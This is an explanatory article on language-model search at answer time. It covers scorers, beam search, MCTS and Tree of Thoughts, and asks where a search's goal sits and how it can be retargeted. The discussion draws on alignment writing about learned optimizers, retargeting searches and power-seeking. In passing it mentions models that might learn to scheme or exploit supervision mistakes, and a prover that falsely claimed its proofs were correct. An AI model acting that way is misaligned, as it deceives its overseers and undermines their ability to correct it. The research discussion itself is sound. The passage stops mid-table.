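# Prompted self-evaluation and trained verifiers: where a language-model search keeps its goal

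## What are the parts of a search that uses a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that extends a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Search methods use this variation by having the model generate many candidate solutions or next steps. A scorer rates each candidate, and a rule directs the remaining computation to the candidates that score well. Researchers group these methods under "test-time scaling" because the extra computation happens while the model is answering a question rather than during training.

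Every search that uses a language model has a goal, such as a valid proof, a program that runs or a polite reply. In one common design, prompted self-evaluation, the same model generates the candidates and is prompted to judge them. In another, the judge is a trained verifier, a model whose weights developers have fitted to labels so that it scores candidates. Anyone can rewrite a prompt in a minute, while retraining a verifier takes data and computing time. Whether the prompt also gives more control over the search's goal depends on which part of the system sets that goal.

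### Proposer, scorer and search rule

The proposer is the language model that generates candidate steps or solutions. The scorer assigns a value to each candidate and can be a prompted model, a trained verifier, or an ordinary program such as a proof checker. The search rule determines which candidates to keep, expand or return. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) divides the system into a proposer and a verifier and treats the search algorithm as a way of using the verifier. The search rule still needs its own name, because the same scores can lead to different answers under different rules.

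Outcome scoring gives one value to a complete solution, and a verifier trained to do this is called an outcome reward model. Process scoring gives a value to each step or partial solution, and a verifier trained to do this is called a process reward model (PRM).

For example, suppose a search must find the final price of an 80-dollar jacket after a 25 percent discount and then a 10 percent tax on the reduced price. The correct answer is 66 dollars. The proposer can open its solution in two ways, A and B, and can finish each opening in two ways. In the invented scores below, the scorer wrongly rates the slick opening B a little above the sound opening A.

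| First step | Its score | Second step | Answer | Score of the complete solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take 25% off 80, which leaves 60 | 0.5 | A1: add 10% of 60 | 66 | 0.9 |
| A | 0.5 | A2: add 10% of 80 | 68 | 0.3 |
| B: merge the percentages into "15% off" | 0.6 | B1: take 15% off 80 | 68 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | B2: subtract 15 from 80 | 65 | 0.2 |

Best-of-n is the simplest search rule. The proposer writes n complete solutions independently, and the rule returns the one with the highest score. If three draws are A2, B1 and A1, the search returns A1, which has the right answer. If they are A2, B1 and B1 again, it returns 68. Even a perfect scorer could not have helped, because no candidate was correct. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that more computation helps only when the model produces useful candidates and the system can evaluate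 them reliably.

Snell and colleagues use a variant that adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Suppose the draws are A2, B1, B1 and A1. Plain best-of-n returns 66 because one solution with that answer has the highest individual score, 0.9. With the same proposer and scorer, the weighted variant returns 68, whose scores total 1.1.

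Beam search selects among partial solutions. The proposer writes several first steps, the scorer rates them, and the rule keeps the best few. The proposer then continues each of those in several ways, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used ten candidates per round, kept five, and drew two continuations from each, counting every line of a solution as a step. On the jacket tree, a beam that keeps one first step keeps B and ends at 68, while a beam that keeps two retains both first steps and can reach A1.

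Once the rule has cut every partial solution that leads to a correct answer, no later computation can recover that answer, as Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. Cutting is safe only if the check never rejects a partial solution that could lead to a correct answer, and learned scorers generally don't guarantee this. When the search commits to one partial solution and returns one completion, Hariri and colleagues say that a partial solution's score should ideally be the expected quality of the result if the proposer continues from there. If the proposer follows A with A1 six times in ten, A is worth 0.6. B is worth 0 because both of its endings are wrong. One can estimate this value by having the proposer finish the partial solution many times and averaging the results, if there is a way to check the finished answers.

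Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), familiar from Go programs, can return to a branch that it has neglected. Each round walks down the tree from the top, adds a new step, obtains a value for it, and passes that value back up to every step on the path. Go programs originally got the value by playing the game out to the end with random moves. A search with a language model may take it from a scorer or from completed attempts. On the way down, a standard rule called UCT picks the step a from the partial solution z that maximises

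Q(z, a) + c · √( ln n(z) / n(z, a) )

Q(z, a) is the average value the search has found so far through step a. The count n(z) is the number of visits to z, n(z, a) is the number of those visits in which the search then took step a, and the constant c sets the weight of exploration. The second term is large for steps with few visits, and the search tries unvisited steps first.

With c = 0.5 on the jacket tree, the search tries each opening once in rounds one and two and records 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. In round three it therefore follows B and adds B1, whose score of 0.4 lowers B's average to 0.5. The top of the tree now has three visits, one through A and two through B. The formula gives A about 1.02 and B about 0.87, so the search returns to A in round four. If the proposer then writes A1, the search has a complete solution scored 0.9 and can return 66. It spent one extra round on B because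 of the same scorer mistake that made the narrow beam miss the answer.

Backtracking can require much more computation, because the tree can grow exponentially with its depth. In *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared MCTS, best-of-n and beam search on mathematics and coding problems, with Llama-3.1-8B as the proposer. MCTS reached 56.1 percent accuracy and generated about 65,000 tokens per problem. Best-of-n reached 54.3 percent with about 15,000 tokens, and beam search reached 56.9 percent with about 10,000. An earlier paper, *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), found that tree search with a process reward model did no better than best-of-n and used more computation.

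### Three contrasts inside one

"Prompted self-evaluation versus a trained process verifier" sounds like a single choice, but it bundles three that a designer can make separately.

Scorers differ most visibly in whether anyone has trained them for the job. *STEC* (2026), a paper on question answering, divides verifiers into training-based and training-free. The word "verifier" can therefore refer to either kind. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt a general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate another model's completed work on a twenty-level scale, with no extra training. They then average the levels, weighting each by the probability that Gemini assigns to it.

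Some scorers fall between prompted self-evaluation and trained verifiers. Zhou and colleagues used judges that were trained to assess responses, but not specifically unfinished ones, so for beam search they added an instruction to assess the response so far and how promising it is. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge steers a beam search by scoring each partial response from 0 to 100 against a written rubric that the proposer never sees. When the judge is an off-the-shelf model other than the proposer, this is prompted scoring by another model.

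The same model can act as both proposer and scorer, and it can be either prompted or trained to evaluate itself. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) covers the prompted kind, in which a model samples many responses and selects among them by verifying its own work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a proof generator that was only prompted to assess itself tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They responded by training one model to both generate and verify proofs, so their final system evaluates itself and is also a trained verifier.

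The remaining choice is whether to score whole solutions or steps. Tree of Thoughts uses prompting to score steps, and *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) describes it as a tree search over self-evaluated steps. The theorem prover in *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) also scores its own intermediate positions, but it is trained to do so. A single model suggests the next lines of a formal proof and, with a different task marker in its prompt, estimates the value of the position.

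| Prompted or trained to score | Scoring model | What it scores | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Same as proposer | Whole solutions | Selection by self-verification in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* |
| Prompted | Same as proposer | Steps | Tree of Thoughts, as Wang and colleagues describe it |
| Prompted | Another model | Whole solutions | Gemini 2.5 Flash rating other models' runs, in Kwok and colleagues |
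| Prompted | Another model | Steps | Beam search with a rubric, as in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, if the judge is off the shelf |
| Trained | Same as proposer | Whole solutions | One model that writes and grades proofs, in Shao and colleagues |
| Trained | Same as proposer | Steps | One model for proof steps and their values, in *Aristotle* |
| Trained | Another model | Whole solutions | Outcome reward models choosing among ten responses, in Zhou and colleagues |
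| Trained | Another model | Steps | A process reward model scoring Llama-3.1-8B, in Xu, Zhang and colleagues |

Experiments often change several parts of a search at once. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm, a tree search that caps the number of partial solutions at each depth, with two kinds of scorer. In one set of runs, a separate, trained process reward model scored the steps of Llama-3.1-8B. In the other, Qwen3 models scored their own steps by answering Yes or No to a prompt asking whether the reasoning so far was correct. The algorithm beat best-of-n by 8.2 percentage points in the first set and, with Qwen3-8B, by 7.7 in the second. The experiments were meant to test whether the algorithm works with either scorer, and the results are decent evidence that it does. They can't be used to judge which scorer is better, because the proposer and most of the problems changed too.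 The scorers also differed both in whether they had been trained to score and in whether they were the same model as the proposer.

According to *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026), work that aims for larger gains from MCTS typically relies on trained process reward models to score steps, so a reader comparing published results may credit the scorer with gains that came from the search rule, or the reverse.

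### Outside search and long reasoning

Since about 2025, much of the work that a search outside the model used to do has moved into the model's own output. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, in which it may try an approach, find an error and start again. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) reports that self-checking and backtracking emerged in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, from reinforcement learning that rewarded the results. On the jacket problem, such a model might start with B, write that the tax applies only to the reduced price, and switch to A.

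Hariri and colleagues distinguish reasoning within a single long output from search proper. Such an output has only one active line of reasoning, so recovery from an early mistake depends on the model revising its own work, with no other partial solution to switch to. It also has no separate score that an engineer could read or replace. The terminology is not settled. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) calls both long reasoning and best-of-n "internal", and reserves "external" for methods that pass the work to a tool such as a test runner.

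Search run outside the model is now mostly used on top of reasoning models. Aristotle runs a hidden chain of thought before each step of its Monte Carlo search. Shao and colleagues used an outer search for competition problems whose proofs their model could not complete within 128,000 tokens. They started with 64 proofs per problem and had the model write 64 assessments of each. They then returned the highest-scoring proofs to the model with criticisms of them. They repeated this until one proof passed all 64 assessments, for at most 16 rounds. The system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

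Search is usually simpler for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The agent does several complete runs, and a scorer chooses one. Kwok and colleagues reached 86.5 percent this way on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks. A perfect selector choosing from every run on the public leaderboard would have reached 98.9 percent, so the proposers had already solved nearly all the tasks and the scorer was the bottleneck.

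Formal theorem proving still uses full tree search, but not always. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that provers for Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, began with trained models inside a tree search, and that a more recent approach gives a general-purpose model access to Lean's tools. *VERITAS* (2026) still uses tree search. A component called the Critic scores each partial proof, a rule much like UCT chooses where to continue, and Lean checks whether a proof is finished. The search therefore has two scorers, the Critic and Lean. A mistaken Critic can waste the whole search budget, but it cannot get a false proof accepted, because Lean makes the final check.

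Search is also used in training. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes best-of-n and tree search as the two dominant ways of sampling from language models, both in post-training (the later stages of a model's training) and at answer time. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) surveys methods that use tree search to build training examples, or that teach a model to reflect and backtrack as a search algorithm does. When a system learns from candidates a scorer selected, training builds the scorer's standards into the proposer's weights, where they remain even when the search is no longer run.

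## What does it mean to locate a search's goal, and to change it?

Asking where a search keeps its goal can mean asking where the system stores an explicit objective, which part changes the result when you change only that part, what outcome the whole system tends towards, or what its training selected for. These questions often have the same answer, so people switch between them without noticing. A thermostat and a chess engine are simple examples in which the answers differ.

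### Four tests

The written-goal test comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a paper about neural networks that learn to run their own searches. In the paper, a system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". This definition depends only on the system's internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it has no goal in this sense because it runs no search. Holding water is the cap's purpose because its designer searched through possible caps for one that would do so.

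The change-one-part test is an experiment in which we alter one component, leave the others alone, and see whether the result changes. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use causal experiments like this to formally define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They also point out that intervening on almost any node in a causal model changes the outcome. Unplugging a computer changes what its chess program plays, but the plug doesn't contain the program's goal. The test is therefore useful only if we also require that the system still does something competently after the change.

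The tendency test ignores the parts and asks where the system ends up from many starting points. It identifies what this comparison calls the effective objective. Its weakness is that everything tends towards something. Hubinger and colleagues concede that even a brick optimizes the objective of behaving exactly like that brick. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a way to tell when a goal is worth attributing. They describe a system's behaviour in two ways, as a device that maps inputs to outputs and as an agent that pursues some objective, and give each description a prior probability of one half. Bayes' rule then gives

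P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent descriptions assigned to the observed actions and D is the probability that the device descriptions assigned to them. A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws predict its curved path better than a wish to reach the ground does.

The selection test concerns a system's history. Hubinger and colleagues use "base objective" for the criterion by which a training process chooses between possible systems. In their example, developers train an agent to reach doors in a maze where every door is red. Training rewards "reach a door" and "reach something red" equally, so it could produce an agent with either goal. The two goals lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. Once training is over, the agent's actions no longer depend on the base objective.

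### A thermostat and a chess engine

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C and its sensor reads two degrees too high, so the room settles at about 18. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a thermostat as carrying "a setpoint and little else", which leaves 20 as the only candidate for a written goal. (Under Hubinger and colleagues' full definition, even the setpoint doesn't qualify, because the thermostat doesn't search.) Either turning the dial or recalibrating the sensor would change the room's temperature, so the change-one-part test points to both parts.

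Kenton and colleagues consider a more drastic change, in which someone replaces the heater with a device that cools. The thermostat still switches the device on whenever the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooling device. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one.

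A thermostat could also learn its rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one that starts by switching the heater at random and learns, by trial, error and reward, the rule "on below 70°F, otherwise off". The target came from the reward, but after training it exists only inside the rule. This thermostat has no dial, so someone who wants 65°F must either retrain it with a different reward or find the number in the rule and edit it.

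A simple chess engine might look a fixed number of moves ahead and count material in the positions it reaches, with nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. Checkmate outweighs any material. Its developers kept each new version only if it won more games than the last. The written goal is the counting formula, while the developers selected for winning. The same moves usually serve both. But if capturing a pawn allows a forced checkmate just beyond the moves the engine searches, it takes the pawn and loses. Reversing the sign of the formula would make the engine give pieces away. Searching two moves deeper would make it refuse the pawn without any change to the formula.

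| Test | Thermostat set to 20 °C, sensor reading 2 degrees high | Chess engine that counts material |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the explicit goal? | The setpoint, 20 | The formula for material and checkmate |
| Which part changes the result when altered alone? | Setpoint, sensor or heater | Formula, search depth or rules of the game |
| What does the whole system tend towards? | A room at about 18 °C | Usually winning, but grabbing material when the punishment lies beyond the horizon |
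| What did its makers select for? | A room at the temperature on the dial | Versions that win games |

A system can also have a clear tendency without a written goal. Orseau and colleagues note that the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go program, plays at a high level even without its tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. That phrase describes the network's behaviour, and an engineer who wanted the network to lose would find no written goal to overwrite.

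### What counts as retargeting

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, if a program is computing the square root of two by repeated correction, someone can overwrite its current estimate and it will still converge on 1.414.

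An optimizing system is retargetable if a microscopic change turns it into one with a different target. A robot that carries a vase to a particular spot is retargetable, because changing a few memory registers makes it carry the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley generally isn't. Flint places a tree in between, because making it grow leaves of a different shape would require editing the genetic code in all of its cells at once.

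Flint's conclusion gives a stricter definition, which requires the changed system to be "equally robust". A robot that takes the vase to the new spot but drops it at the slightest nudge might satisfy the looser definition but would fail this one. The stricter version suits the question here because many tiny changes to a robot's code merely break it. Flint contrasts these with a change such as flipping a sign, which leaves the robot as capable as before but makes it push a ball to the highest point of a valley instead of the lowest.

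Flint doubts, though, that we can generally identify which part of a system does the optimizing. A person can't earn money without a liver, but it would be odd to call the liver an optimizer of income. Flint compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. If Flint is right, "the goal is in the scorer" is an incomplete description of any search. We can still compare a prompt with a trained verifier by asking which small changes give the search a new target but leave it competent.

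John Wentworth's 2022 post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search* gives retargeting a narrower meaning. It proposes a way to make an AI pursue what its developers intend. Wentworth assumes that the AI has formed an internal concept of some suitable target, such as what the user wants, and has developed a general-purpose search process that can take different targets. Researchers with good enough tools for reading neural networks would find both and rewire the search to aim at the concept.

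Flint counts any small change with the right effect as retargeting, but Wentworth's version needs a search process with something like a slot for the target. If the slot exists, developers can set the target directly, which removes what Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem, the gap between the objective used in training and the one the trained model optimizes. Developers must still choose a good target, and Wentworth would not trust the plan with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

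Engineers who run a search outside the model don't have to find where the scores enter it, because they wrote the search rule. They still have to express the target so that the scorer assigns scores as they intended.

### A formal definition, and why it is too weak here

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define retargetability mathematically. A decision-maker takes a parameter θ, for instance a list of how much each outcome is worth. Let f(X | θ) be the probability that it then chooses an outcome in the set X, and let φ·θ be the parameter after a permutation φ has shuffled its entries. The decision-maker is retargetable from A to B, in their simplest version, if there is a single permutation φ such that

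for every θ with f(B | θ) < f(A | θ), it holds that f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ).

In words, one fixed reshuffle turns every setting that favours A into a setting that favours B.

In their example, Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Set A contains only death, and set B contains the two fruits. If Pac-Man picks the outcome with the highest value, and death, cherry and apple are worth 10, 5 and 0, he dies. Swapping the values of death and cherry makes him go for the cherry instead. The same swap works for every list of values that ranks death highest, so this decision-maker is retargetable from death to fruit.

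It is not retargetable in the other direction. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be arranged in six ways, of which two favour death and four favour a fruit, and no reshuffle can map four distinct arrangements onto two. Turner and Tadepalli generalise this count by showing that if n suitable permutations take each setting that favours A to settings that favour B, and the results are all different, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. They base the claim about power in their title on the fact that staying alive keeps more outcomes available than dying does.

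The definition does not require competence. A Pac-Man who ignores the values and picks at random reaches a fruit two times in three under every setting. Because no setting makes death more likely than fruit, he never violates the condition and counts as retargetable, while a Pac-Man who always dies does not. Turner and Tadepalli made the definition broad deliberately, because they wanted a result that covers far more than perfect optimizers. It is too broad for someone trying to steer a search, so Flint's requirement of equal robustness must be added back.

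For reinforcement learning, Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process, with the reward function as the parameter. Kenton and colleagues similarly distinguish the training process, which adapts to a changed environment, from the frozen policy it produces, which generally doesn't. By the same reasoning, a finished verifier might be very hard to redirect even though the procedure that produced it can easily produce another with a different goal.

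### A new problem or a new standard

Many apparent examples of retargeting only change the problem a system is given. The task input is the particular problem, and the criterion is what counts as a good answer to it. If the jacket in the earlier example costs 120 dollars instead of 80, the task input has changed, but a scorer that rewards correct answers does not need to change. The criterion changes if the user now wants the shortest correct explanation.

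A change to a search alters its goal if the same answer to the same problem now deserves a different score. For example, a three-line solution that reaches 66 dollars keeps its score if only the result matters, but loses some if brevity matters too. A prompt can contain both the problem and the instructions for judging answers, so editing it may change either one.

The distinction weakens an argument that Wentworth made in the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone could retarget the search in an adult human, even with full access to the person's brain. Wentworth replied that we retarget people constantly, and listed tasks from one man's job, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. These tasks are very different, but the man may have judged his work on all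 of them by the same standard, roughly whether the job got done to the satisfaction of the people involved. The list is therefore good evidence that people can take on new task inputs, but weaker evidence that one can change what they count as success.

### Five ways to be weaker

"Retraining is a weaker way to change the goal" could mean at least five things. One is that retraining may reach fewer goals, just as a thermostat's dial can set a range of temperatures but can't make the air dry. Roughly speaking, Turner and Tadepalli's definition addresses only this meaning, since it depends only on whether some setting leads to B, not on what it takes to get there.

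Flint's word "microscopic" describes the physical size of the change, which is a poor guide to how much work the method takes. Wentworth's rewiring might alter very little inside a network and still depend on years of research into how to find the right place to change.

Fidelity is how closely the new goal matches the intended one. Suppose the owner of the faulty thermostat wants 22 degrees and turns the dial from 20 to 22, but gets 20. Turning the dial takes little effort and works every time, but the room ends up two degrees too cold. Retraining can miss the intended goal in a less regular way, as when the agent in the maze learns to look for red things.

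Flint's stricter wording requires a search to stay competent after its goal changes. A search may take on the new goal but pursue it badly, because the knowledge that made it efficient was specific to the old goal.

Finally, a change to the goal may reach only part of the system. If an engineer changes the scorer to reward short proofs but the proposer still writes long ones, the search will return the shortest of those long proofs. Shah raised a version of this worry in the discussion of Wentworth's post. Shah thought that a model might well consider ten plans, or even a million, and choose the best, but that which plans it generated would matter most.

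These measures don't reduce to a single scale. A method could be faithful but need a lot of resources, or need few resources but be unreliable, so calling it weak is ambiguous without saying in which respect.

### Do the shortcuts survive a change of goal?

Of the five, competence has drawn the most argument. One commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* wrote that Stockfish, a leading chess program, has a retargetable search but gets its speed from specialised heuristics for quickly judging whether a move is likely to win. If its goal were changed to maximising the largest number of pawns it ever has, it could not use those heuristics, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Taken literally, that goal is trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and never gains another. Finishing with as many pawns as possible is a goal that illustrates the same point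 without this problem. Winning often requires giving up pawns, so a heuristic that rates such sacrifices highly would steer the new search the wrong way.

Shah made a similar objection about A*, a standard method for finding routes. A* extends the partial route with the lowest sum of the distance already covered and a heuristic, which is an estimate of the distance remaining. Shah argued that changing the goal requires changing the heuristic too, and that there is no clear way to find the new one.

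Wentworth answered that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal, and that a system can generate them automatically by dropping a constraint. If it ignores the walls of a maze, for example, the straight-line distance between any two points is a usable estimate of the journey between them. Wentworth expected general-purpose search in trained systems to combine methods for generating heuristics with stored heuristics of this kind.

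The reply works for new destinations, but a new destination is a new task input. If the maze, start and end stay the same but the goal becomes the route with the fewest turns instead of the shortest one, straight-line distance is almost useless for judging a partial route. Wentworth's other suggestion, generating a fresh heuristic for each goal, would solve this if the system can do it. The Stockfish objection therefore seems right about stored judgements of what is promising but wrong about knowledge of how the environment works, since Stockfish could still use its rules for how a knight moves.

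In a language-model search, the objection applies most directly to scorers that rate partial solutions. Unlike scores for complete solutions, these scores ideally predict how good the finished solution will be, so a new criterion can make them all wrong at once.

Shah eventually accepted that a system might work as Wentworth imagined, with a search that calls itself on smaller problems and whose outermost call researchers could redirect. But Shah still expected real systems to be much more tuned to the domains they were trained on, and search to play a minor part.

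### "One compact element"

The argument resumed in a later forum thread, after OpenAI had released its o-series of reasoning models. One participant cited Shah's earlier view that search is too inefficient to matter much inside trained models, and called it ironic now that researchers were so excited about using more computation at answer time. The participant predicted that the new models would in effect generate many attempts and prune them with an evaluator that is easy to swap. The evaluator might be the model's own judgement against a target in a prompt, or an external theorem prover. The participant argued that anyone could then retarget the search by changing "one compact element", namely "the prompt, or the evaluator function".

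Shah agreed that near-future systems would be easy to retarget in this way, but said this was nothing new, since anyone can "retarget" a chatbot by changing its prompt. Shah doubted that the first transformative AI systems would contain an explicitly represented goal that someone could find and replace. If changing the prompt were still enough to retarget a superintelligence, Shah wrote, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem. In that case, models would not have learned to scheme, for example, or to exploit systematic mistakes in their supervision. Shah considers this plausible, but assumes there is a problem to solve when judging a plan like Wentworth's.

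The two sides therefore agreed on the narrow point. The participant who spoke of one compact element was applying the change-one-part test, while Shah was asking for a written goal inside the model. Shah's reservation about exploited mistakes concerns fidelity, because a search can respond to every edit of its prompt and still optimize for a goal other than the one written there.

The prediction about the mechanism fits only some current systems. A reasoning model working alone has no separate evaluator to swap. A search run outside the model does have one, but replacing it can be harder than changing the prompt, a difference hidden by the phrase "the prompt, or the evaluator function". A theorem prover is easy to plug in because it already exists, but there is usually no trained verifier for a new criterion, so somebody has to make one.

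## Where is the goal when a prompted model does the scoring?

When the scorer is a prompted language model, the obvious place to look for the search's goal is the prompt. Tree of Thoughts is a good test of this because its prompts and code are public and short enough to read in full. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with GPT-4 as both proposer and scorer, on tasks that were hard for GPT-4 as of May 2023. The results are dated, but the design is still a clear example of prompted self-evaluation.

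### Propose, value, vote and prune

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Tree of Thoughts splits a solution into three equations, each replacing two numbers with one. After 13 − 9 = 4, the numbers left are 4, 4 and 10.

Each round starts with the propose prompt. It contains one worked example, which lists eight possible next steps for the numbers 2, 8, 8 and 14. The numbers currently left in the search come after the example, and GPT-4 continues the pattern by listing steps for them.

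GPT-4 then uses the value prompt to evaluate whether the numbers left after a step can reach 24. It writes out a few attempts and ends with "sure", "likely" or "impossible", three times for each candidate. The program, published with the prompts in Yao (2023), *tree of thought llm*, counts 20 points for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0.001 for "impossible", and adds up the three scores. It keeps the five candidates with the highest totals, which makes this a beam search.

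If a branch has exactly 24 left after three equations, the program prompts GPT-4 to write the whole solution as one equation, then to check whether that equation uses each input once and equals 24. This check matters because the value prompt contains only the numbers left, without the steps that produced them. If GPT-4 wrote "4 + 10 = 20" and left 4 and 20, the branch would look excellent because 4 + 20 = 24.

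The other two tasks use different rules. In creative writing, GPT-4 has to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence. It drafts five plans, votes five times on which is most promising, writes five passages from the winning plan and votes again. Yao and colleagues chose voting because coherence is hard to rate directly but easier to compare.

For five-by-five crosswords, the search follows one branch as far as it can. It fills in the most promising word, and GPT-4 judges for each remaining clue whether some word could still fit. If GPT-4 rates any clue impossible, the program abandons the branch and backs up.

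### What the search achieved

Tree of Thoughts solved 74 percent of 100 fairly hard games. GPT-4 solved 4 percent with chain-of-thought prompting, in which it writes its intermediate steps and its answer in one pass. In Yao's rerun for the public code, Tree of Thoughts solved 69 percent, and Yao attributes the difference to GPT-4's random sampling.

The comparison with 4 percent overstates the method's advantage, since the search calls GPT-4 many times per game. Chain-of-thought prompting reached 49 percent when it was given 100 attempts per game and a game counted as solved if any attempt was right, which amounts to best-of-100 with a perfect scorer. A search that kept only one candidate per round reached 45 percent, so a large part of the gain came from keeping several. About 60 percent of the chain-of-thought samples had already failed by the end of their first step, and a search that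 keeps other candidates can still solve the game after such a mistake.

The crossword search got 60 percent of words right, compared with 15.6 percent for chain of thought, and solved 4 of 20 puzzles. Some of its failures came from the scorer. GPT-4 sometimes rated a clue impossible when the puzzle was already solved, probably because small crosswords rely on rare and obsolete words. For example, it treated "agend", an old form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda".

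Yao and colleagues also ran the search without pruning. It found correct solutions to four puzzles, three of which the pruned search could not solve within its limit of 100 steps. Pruning still gave better results overall, even with a flawed scorer. Without pruning, the search submitted only one of its four correct solutions, because the simple rule for choosing which grid to submit missed the others, and its share of correct words fell to 41.5 percent.

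### A third kind of heuristic

Engineers programmed the heuristic that the chess computer Deep Blue used to judge positions, while AlphaGo learned its own. Yao and colleagues present a third kind, in which a language model judges a position by reasoning about it in writing. They say this can be more flexible than programmed rules and can need less data than a learned model. A survey by Sharon also describes Tree of Thoughts systems in terms of classical heuristic search.

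The claim about data is plausible, because the value prompt for the Game of 24 contains eight worked examples, and nobody could train a useful verifier from scratch on eight labels. But the "third kind" is a mixture of the other two. GPT-4 learned its arithmetic and vocabulary in training, though not for this purpose, and the points for "sure", "likely" and "impossible" come from an ordinary programmed rule, which is marked "ad hoc" in a comment in Yao's code. The method is new in that a designer can choose what the learned judgement assesses by writing a sentence.

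### Where the number 24 appears

The number 24 does not appear in the propose prompt. The prompt's one example lists arithmetic steps without showing what they are for, so GPT-4 proposes moves without being told the goal. The number does appear in the value prompt's instruction and worked examples, in the final check, and in the prompt for writing out the answer. It is also in the program, which checks whether 24 is the only number left before prompting for an answer.

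Even so, the propose prompt may partly reflect the goal by favouring small numbers, which suit a target of 24 better than a target of 500. None of the eight steps in its example produces a number above 16, although 8 × 8 and 8 × 14 were available. A reimplementation hosted by Wolfram uses the same prompt and shows two lists of first steps for 4, 5, 6 and 10. Neither list contains a result above 20, although five of the six possible products are larger. Two lists are weak evidence, however, and in a run that Yao reports, GPT-4 did propose 5 × 6 = 30 as a second step.

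Other designs put the target number elsewhere. In a version from LangChain, which makes tools for building on language models, the proposer's instructions specify equations that equal 24, and a few lines of code score them. If the target were changed only in the scoring code, the proposer would still generate equations meant to equal 24, and the code would reject them.

### Changing 24 to 36

Changing the target in Yao's system from 24 to 36 changes the goal, because the task input is only the four numbers and the target is in the prompts. The expression (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) is a correct answer to 4, 9, 10 and 13 under the old prompts but a wrong one under the new. In some systems, a new target would be a new problem rather than a new goal. For example, a puzzle dataset on Hugging Face states a target in each question, such as making 36 from 6, 8, 11 and 12. There the target is part of the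 task input, and the criterion, a valid expression that equals the target, never changes.

After 13 − 9 = 4, the search has 4, 4 and 10 left. Two of the possible next steps are 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 10 = 40, which leaves 4 and 40. The first pair reaches 24, as 4 × 6, but cannot reach 36. The second reaches 36, as 40 − 4, but cannot reach 24. With a scorer that makes no mistakes, the totals over three verdicts are:

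| Numbers left | Total when the target is 24 | Total when the target is 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 60 | 0.003 |
| 4 and 40 | 0.003 | 60 |

The pruning reverses even though GPT-4's weights, the propose prompt and the search rule are unchanged. In an illustration by Yao and colleagues, the first step, 4 + 9 = 13, leaves 10, 13 and 13. The scorer calculates that 10 + 13 + 13 = 36 and answers "impossible". With the new target of 36, the same calculation would have led it to answer "sure".

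To get this reversal from the actual system, someone has to edit a good deal of text.

| Place | What it contains now | What a target of 36 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Propose prompt | No target | No edit |
| Value prompt, instruction | "can reach 24" | "can reach 36" |
| Value prompt, example 10 14 | Makes 24, "sure" | New working and "impossible" |
| Value prompt, example 4 4 10 | Tries 18, then 36, then finds 24, "sure" | Stop at 36 and delete the last line of working |
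| Value prompt, example 4 9 11 | Makes 24, "sure" | New working and "impossible" |
| Value prompt, example 5 7 8 | "I cannot obtain 24 now", "likely" | Change the number in the remark |
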